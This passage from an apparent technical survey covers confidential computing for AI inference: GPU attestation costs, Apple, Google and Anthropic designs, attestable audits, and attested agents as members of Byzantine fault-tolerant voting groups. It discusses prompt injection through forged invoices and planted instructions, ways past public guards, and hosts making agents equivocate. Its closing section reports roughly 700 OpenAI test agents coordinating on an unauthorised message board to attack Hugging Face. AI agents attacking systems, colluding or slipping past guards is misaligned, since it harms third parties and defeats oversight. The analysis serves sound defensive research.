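Large models need GPUs, so the protected area has to include them. In NVIDIA's confidential mode, the processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange, and the GPU releases the keys only after attestation succeeds.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs. With well-configured software, protection reduced a large model's throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With standard software, the loss was 30% to 40% in some configurations. Protection also made training on eight GPUs 10% to 13% slower.

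In confidential mode, the GPU calculates as fast as before, and the delay comes from communication. Each piece of work that the processor submits to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer because it goes through an encrypted channel. In a test program that imitated a language model, each step of text generation took about 181 submissions, and confidential mode made the step 2.4 times as long. When the researchers recorded the whole step in advance and submitted it as one unit, it took only 4% longer.

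Other teams measured higher costs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that serving models on newer NVIDIA GPUs lost 13% to 27% of throughput, although the GPUs' own calculations were almost unaffected. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested an older H100 that had to keep swapping models in and out of memory. Without protection, its throughput was 45% to 70% higher. A cost of 1% to 3% therefore seems achievable for an operator who tunes the software and keeps one model loaded. (Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, as do Yin and Wang.)

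### Who holds the list of approved software?

Apple, Google and Anthropic have published designs for running models this way, mainly to keep users' data or the weights secret. The designs differ in who decides which software is acceptable.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes the hashes of all the software on its servers in a transparency log. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested hashes appear in this log, so Apple cannot secretly give one user different software. Outside researchers can inspect the software once Apple publishes it. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to do so, so a device may trust a version that no outsider has examined yet.

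In June 2026, Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chips. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that software components which could leak user data need evidence from at least two independent manufacturers. One stolen key would therefore not be enough to imitate them. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

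Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service that runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips. The user's device checks the first server it contacts, and Google's servers then check each other. Google compares the servers' attestation evidence with internal reference values and gives a secret key to the servers that pass. It publishes hashes of the server software and has had an outside auditor review the system. But at launch in November 2025, outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, and Google listed such inspection as a future step.

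*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a design meant to protect the weights of Claude models and users' data. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a small trusted loader. A TPM measures the loader's machine as it starts, and a separate key server releases the decryption keys only if the measurements are correct. The rest of the inference software stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires review by several engineers.

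Here the key server holds the list of approved software, and Anthropic is considering letting other parties run their own key servers. Anthropic described the work as early research and still relied on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines.

### Evaluations inside a TEE

A hash of the weights shows which model is running but says nothing about how it performs. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, connect the hash to a test result without requiring the developer and the auditor to trust each other:

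1. The developer sends the encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. Both first check the TEE's attestation.
2. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model and the test program from tampering with the measurements. It then publishes a signed report that binds the result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions.
3. When a user later sends a prompt, another TEE loads the model and checks its hash against the published report. It returns the answer with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result.

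The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model to pass this test. The user can later show a regulator that an audited model gave a harmful answer.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors, and tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. They issued 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks:

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
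|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (pieces of words) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The paper's figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for the processor without an enclave. At the same prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the difference comes from using an ordinary processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as normal inference. The later GPU measurements suggest it could cost much less.

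To fit the model into the enclave, the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits. Their protocol can attest that a compressed model came from a particular original, which lets a developer audit the small version and deploy the large one. But the model scored several points higher on the knowledge test when it ran at higher precision on the GPU, so an audit of the compressed model describes the original only approximately.

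### What the hashes leave out

All these comparisons need a reference value that someone approved in advance. That is possible for weights and a system prompt, which stay the same for weeks. It is not possible for the rest of the text that an agent works from:

- **Conversation and memory.** Both change with every exchange. The host may also return an old copy of the agent's saved memory after a restart, just as it can with a module's sealed counter.
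- **Retrieved documents.** Omega's method of hashing inputs could record which document the agent read, but the hash would not show whether the document was accurate or contained instructions from an attacker.
- **Tool results.** An approved tool may consist of a few lines of code that query another company's server. The code's hash stays the same whatever the server answers.
- **Other models.** If the agent sends part of its task to a model elsewhere, its attestation covers the program that sends the request. The other model needs an attestation of its own. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure*, for instance, the monitor checks the first agent but not the agents that the request reaches later.

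If the bank's agent approves a payment after reading a forged invoice, every hash in its attestation can still be correct.

### Proving an output without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output, without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short value that, like a hash, fixes the weights. The operator then computes a proof for each output, which anyone can check against the commitment. The proof relies on mathematics, so breaking into a processor would not help anyone forge it.

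The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* estimates that zero-knowledge proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude. Even a thousandfold slowdown would turn a ten-second answer into one that takes almost three hours. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) likewise calls these proofs "prohibitive" and treats TEEs as the efficient alternative.

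An auditor who has the weights can instead run the model again on the recorded prompt. Each re-run takes about as much computation as the original answer, but the auditor can check only a random sample. If an operator secretly used a cheaper model for 300 answers and the auditor re-runs a random 1% of all answers, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 300. The check works only if the auditor can tell a substituted answer from a genuine one, which is harder than comparing two texts.

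Language models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates. The operator can make this repeatable by recording the random number generator's starting value. Rounding is harder to control. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, but gives 1 when the subtraction is done first.

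A GPU adds up thousands of products in parallel for each step of a model. The order of the additions can depend on the type of GPU, how many GPUs share the work, and how many other users' requests the server is processing. Some software also times several versions of an operation and keeps the fastest, which may differ between machines. Asad and Grunseid warn that this selection is unreliable in confidential mode, because the GPU restricts precise timers to prevent side-channel attacks.

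The differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if two candidates for the next token have almost the same score, a rounding error can change which one is chosen. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the answer may differ too. Two honest runs of the same model can therefore produce texts with different hashes.

Operators can fix the order of all the additions, but this may slow the model down, and the auditor then needs compatible hardware and software. The auditor can instead feed the recorded answer back into the model and check that each token had a plausible score. This tolerates rounding errors and is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process all the tokens at once. But a slightly compressed version of the model may also pass, and a dishonest operator might use one to save money.

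A TEE's report binds an output to the run that produced it, so the output doesn't have to be compared with that of another run. If several replicas each run the model, a client that waits for f+1 matching replies may never get them, because outputs can differ even when every replica is honest and runs the same weights.

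## Does attestation make an AI agent a trusted component?

Suppose the bank wants seven AI agents, each run by a different company, to jointly decide which payments to release. Seven replicas with sound trusted counters tolerate three Byzantine faults. Whether the seven agents can also tolerate three depends on what the hardware protects in each one: a counter that numbers the agent's messages, a program that filters them, or the whole agent.

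### A counter beside the agent

The most cautious design treats the agent as an untrusted host. An attacker may have hijacked or replaced the model, but a small module still gives each of the agent's messages a number that it never reuses. The argument for 2f+1 holds whatever a faulty host runs, so it also covers a faulty language model. The group gains nothing unless all the agents, or at least more than two-thirds of them, have counters. The honest agents also need an ordinary program to check certificates and count votes, so that the model only has to supply proposals and verdicts.

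*PCM* (2026) puts the trusted part in a separate signing service. The service signs an agent's messages and records its actions in an append-only log, and the design assumes an attacker fully controls the agent. *Right to History* (2026) also keeps an append-only log of agents' actions and cites A2M as a precedent. Both logs let others check what an agent did. Nobody seems to have proposed using such a module to reduce the size of a group of language-model agents from 3f+1 to 2f+1.

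In *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, Metere (2026) considered using 2f+1 replicas for a related purpose and rejected it. His company, Enclawed, develops software that supervises AI agents on supercomputers. A group of coordinators, which are ordinary programs, votes on which machines may keep working. Metere objects that a single module restarted from old state would make a group of 2f+1 unsafe. He also wants to identify and remove any coordinator that breaks the protocol. Two conflicting decisions may expose only one such coordinator in a group of seven with quorums of four, but they expose at least four in a group of ten with quorums of seven. He therefore keeps 3f+1 coordinators and uses the hardware only to protect their signing keys.

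Both objections apply only once a module has failed, because sound modules would prevent the conflicting decisions. They are reasons to plan for some broken modules, as in the formula n ≥ 2f + k + 1, and they apply to any replica, whether or not it contains an AI model.

### A guard around the agent

In the second design, an attested program stands between the model and everyone else and blocks messages that break its rules. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes one such system. The guard's code is public, and the hardware measures it at startup. The guard then loads the developer's private agent, which the hardware does not measure. For each answer, the hardware signs the guard's hash together with a hash of the question and the answer. A user can verify, without seeing how the agent works, that the answer passed through the guard.

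The researchers tested this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with agents that used GPT-5.1. Generating and checking answers took 25% to 38% longer than without the enclave, and each signature added about a tenth of a second.

A guard of this kind limits what an agent can say but does not stop it from equivocating. The signed evidence contains no counter value, so a dishonest developer could put the same question to the agent twice, get two different acceptable answers and send each to a different peer. A group of such agents would still need 3f+1 members. If the guard also numbered the messages, or remembered how the agent had voted on each payment, 2f+1 would be enough. (These thresholds follow from the earlier arguments. The paper itself does not deal with voting.)

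The guard's value therefore depends on how accurately it blocks harmful messages. In the tests, the safety model Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe cases, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. A dishonest developer can also study the public guard and look for ways past it. The researchers warn that proving a guard ran does not prove safety.

Metere's guard uses fixed rules instead of a second model. It checks each command an agent issues to start a computing job against the site's policy, and refuses anything it cannot fully interpret. In one test, planted instructions led 16 agents to attempt 24 forbidden launches. The guard blocked all of them and allowed all 108 legitimate launches. But Metere acknowledges that an agent can still run an approved program with the wrong parameters or misreport its results.

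AEGIS, the system in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), instead attests whether an agent's actions fit limits derived from the job it is allowed to do. For the bank, these limits might restrict payments to known suppliers and a maximum amount. A payment could meet them even if the supplier had not delivered the goods.

### The whole agent as the trusted component

The boldest design assumes that an attested agent either does its job correctly or stops. Attestation rules out much of what makes a Byzantine replica dangerous, because the company that runs the agent cannot secretly change the weights, the system prompt or the code. A bank that has tested a model on 10,000 invoices also knows that the deployed copy is the same model, so the test results still apply.

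Omega attests an agent's code, models and inputs, which provides much of the evidence needed to treat the agent as a trusted component. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, describes how agents could use that evidence to check each other before they work together. Engraft and Chimera set a precedent with ordinary replicas by running an entire crash-tolerant protocol inside a TEE. *Pirateship* (2026) criticises systems of this kind for ignoring common-mode failures of the TEE.

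If the assumption held, the bank would still need seven agents to tolerate three faults, because crash-tolerant groups also need 2f+1 members. But it could act on one agent's answer, as NxBFT's clients do, instead of waiting for four that match. Differences in how honest agents word their answers would then not matter.

Nobody appears to argue that attestation justifies this assumption for language models, though two papers make similar assumptions for other reasons. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (2026) studies agents that decide when to repair replicas. It places these agents in a protected part of each machine and assumes that they can fail only by crashing. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) has several models perform the same task and vote on the result. It treats a model's errors as crash faults on the grounds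 that the model is not malicious, and concludes that 2f+1 agents are enough.

However, a mistaken model casts a wrong vote instead of going silent like a crashed replica. Majority voting does work with 2f+1 agents if at most f are wrong, but for a different reason. All the answers go to one place to be counted, so an agent cannot tell different voters different things.

The assumption also fails the shielding principle, because an attack can reach the agent through its own interface. An agent's behavior has to depend on prompts, documents and tool results, whereas a counter returns the next number regardless of the message its host supplies.

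*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) compares such prompt injections with a malicious host that returns false values to an enclave. In one example, the host suggests where a table stores a key. If the key isn't there, the enclave searches the table itself, so a false suggestion does no harm. An agent has no equally simple way to check whether an invoice is genuine. The paper measures agents against an imaginary model that never obeys untrusted content, but attestation cannot show that a real model behaves this way.

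The company that hosts the agent can use the interface to make it equivocate. The company starts two copies, gives one a genuine invoice and the other a forged one, and sends their conflicting verdicts to different peers, both with valid attestations. A group of fully attested agents therefore still needs 3f+1 members unless a counter also prevents rollback and cloning.

| What the hardware protects | What a faulty agent can still do | Agents needed to agree | Matching answers a client needs |
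|---|---|---|---|
| A counter | Say anything, but not different things to different peers | 2f+1 | f+1 |
| A guard | Say anything the guard allows | 3f+1, or 2f+1 if the guard also prevents equivocation | f+1 |
| The whole agent | By assumption, only stop | 2f+1 if a counter also prevents equivocation, otherwise 3f+1 | 1, if the assumption holds |

Other researchers also doubt that identifying the software is enough. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that attestation cannot show that private code has any particular property. It suggests that a language model inside a TEE could inspect the code and publish a score tied to the code's hash, though users would then have to trust that model's judgement. *Who Governs the Machine?* calls for "capability attestation", arguing that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough for governance.

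### Agreeing on a bad decision

Suppose a hijacked agent proposes a $1 million payment based on a forged invoice. Its counter ensures that the other six agents all receive the same proposal, but the certificate doesn't show whether the invoice is genuine. Replicas in an ordinary replicated service vote only on the order of requests, whereas the bank wants the agents to vote on whether the payment is justified.

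Classical Byzantine protocols assume nothing about how faulty replicas behave. Ordinary programs can use them to agree on which proposal comes first, whoever wrote it, but cannot ensure that the proposal is good. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) is therefore only partly right when it argues that these protocols do not apply to such agents because the protocols assume deterministic and verifiable behaviour.

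In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu (2026) study groups of AI agents that approve or reject proposed actions. In their example, the agents vote on a request to give an account write access to a live system. They all see the same evidence and follow the voting protocol, and none of them equivocates, but a quorum still approves the request even though it breaches a security boundary.

They prove that no rule based only on signed votes can prevent this. The agents may cast the same votes in two situations, one where the action is acceptable and one where it is harmful. A rule that depends only on the votes can't approve the acceptable action without also approving the harmful one. The group therefore needs something more, such as a deterministic check, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a limit on how many honest agents will wrongly approve the same action.

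He and Yu write this limit as e. It excludes the Byzantine agents and holds with a chosen level of confidence. To stop f Byzantine agents and e mistaken ones from approving a harmful action together, a quorum must have at least f + e + 1 members. This reveals a drawback of smaller groups. For f = 3, the usual quorum sizes give:

| Group | Quorum | Honest agents that must err for a harmful action to pass |
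|---|---|---|
| 7 agents with counters | 4 | 1 |
| 10 agents without counters | 7 | 4 |

In the group of seven, the three Byzantine agents need only one honest agent to make a mistake. The bank could require five votes instead of four, but the three Byzantine agents could then block every payment by staying silent. To tolerate both problems, the group needs

n ≥ 2f + e + 1.

If as many as f honest agents may err together, this gives 3f+1 again, even if every counter works perfectly. The group needs still more members if some honest agents might wrongly reject good payments. (The comparison and the formula are arithmetic based on He and Yu's condition, not results they state for trusted modules.)

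### Do language models make the same mistakes?

If honest agents rarely erred together, e would be small. Patel and colleagues assume that different runs of a model, or different models, make independent errors. If each of five agents is wrong 5% of the time, a majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. But if 1% of invoices mislead all five, the majority is wrong at least 1% of the time, and He and Yu prove that adding more copies of the same model cannot reduce this.

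Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They used existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
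| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models made fewer errors, but those errors were more likely to be shared, even between models from different companies.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models with people instead. It reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research. Newer models have since replaced the ones these two studies tested, and neither study included an attacker who searches for inputs that mislead several models at once.

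Attestation can help a little here by showing that the bank's seven agents run seven different models, and that no company has secretly switched to a popular one. But it can't show that the models make different mistakes.

### Experiments with groups of agents

A group of agents may also fail to agree on anything. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a simple task. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to agree on one of these numbers. In each round, each agent sent the others a proposal and a reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The simulation delivered every message and gave all recipients the same version, so no agent could equivocate.

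Even without faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Mentioning that faulty agents might exist lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. An ordinary program could solve this version of the task in one round by always adopting the lowest proposal.

The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones. The group succeeded even less often, mostly because it ran out of time. It seldom stopped with a wrong result.

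Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar test in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, with 15 honest agents based on a small Llama model. The classical formula implies that a suitable algorithm could have tolerated up to seven Byzantine agents. At the standard setting, the honest agents all agreed in 7 of 10 runs with no Byzantine agents, 1 of 10 with two, and 3 of 10 with four.

Anand and Pappas then added a filter. With two Byzantine agents, for example, it removed the two lowest and two highest proposals before an honest agent saw the rest. With this filter, all ten runs succeeded with either two or four Byzantine agents. It still worked when the researchers overestimated the number of Byzantine agents and removed six proposals from each end. But the Byzantine agents were told to propose extreme values, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who chose less extreme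 values might get past it.

Stubborn agents had a similar effect in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026). When 10% of the agents refused to change their opinion, the share of groups that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero for Llama, but only to 83% from 100% for one Gemma model. The stubborn agents prevented agreement but did not persuade the others. Agreement was also no sign of being right, since groups using four of the eight models tested regularly reached confident agreement on false claims through discussion.

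*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports much better results. Groups of seven agents solved school mathematics problems and maintained consensus in most network layouts with up to six malicious members. With six malicious members, though, only one agent is honest, so this result shows that the agent can ignore bad advice but doesn't show that honest agents can agree. Agents can also work out the answers to mathematics problems without consulting each other.

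The same paper proposes giving more weight to confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that this relies on Byzantine agents reporting their confidence honestly. *Persuasion from Within* (2026), which places one Byzantine insider among four agents, does not let the agents state their confidence in text because they could easily manipulate it.

Trusted counters would not have helped in Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, because the simulation already prevented equivocation. A few lines of ordinary code changed the result in Anand and Pappas's experiment. These results support leaving the agreement protocol to conventional software and using the models only for proposals and verdicts. Most of these experiments used small models, so larger models may fail less often.

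### When more than half join in

The formulas also assume that no more than f agents are faulty, which is hard to justify if the agents run the same model and can influence each other. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. It found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran one internal OpenAI model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

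A group of 1,200 replicas can tolerate 399 Byzantine faults without trusted modules and 599 with them, and 700 exceeds both limits. However, the agents were not voting on anything, and the 1,200 include only those that used the message board. Seven hundred is a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started.

Agents running the same approved model would all have presented the same valid hash, whether or not they joined the attack, so attestation of weights and code would probably not have distinguished the 700 from the other 500. This is an inference from METR's counts, which do not directly cover attestation.
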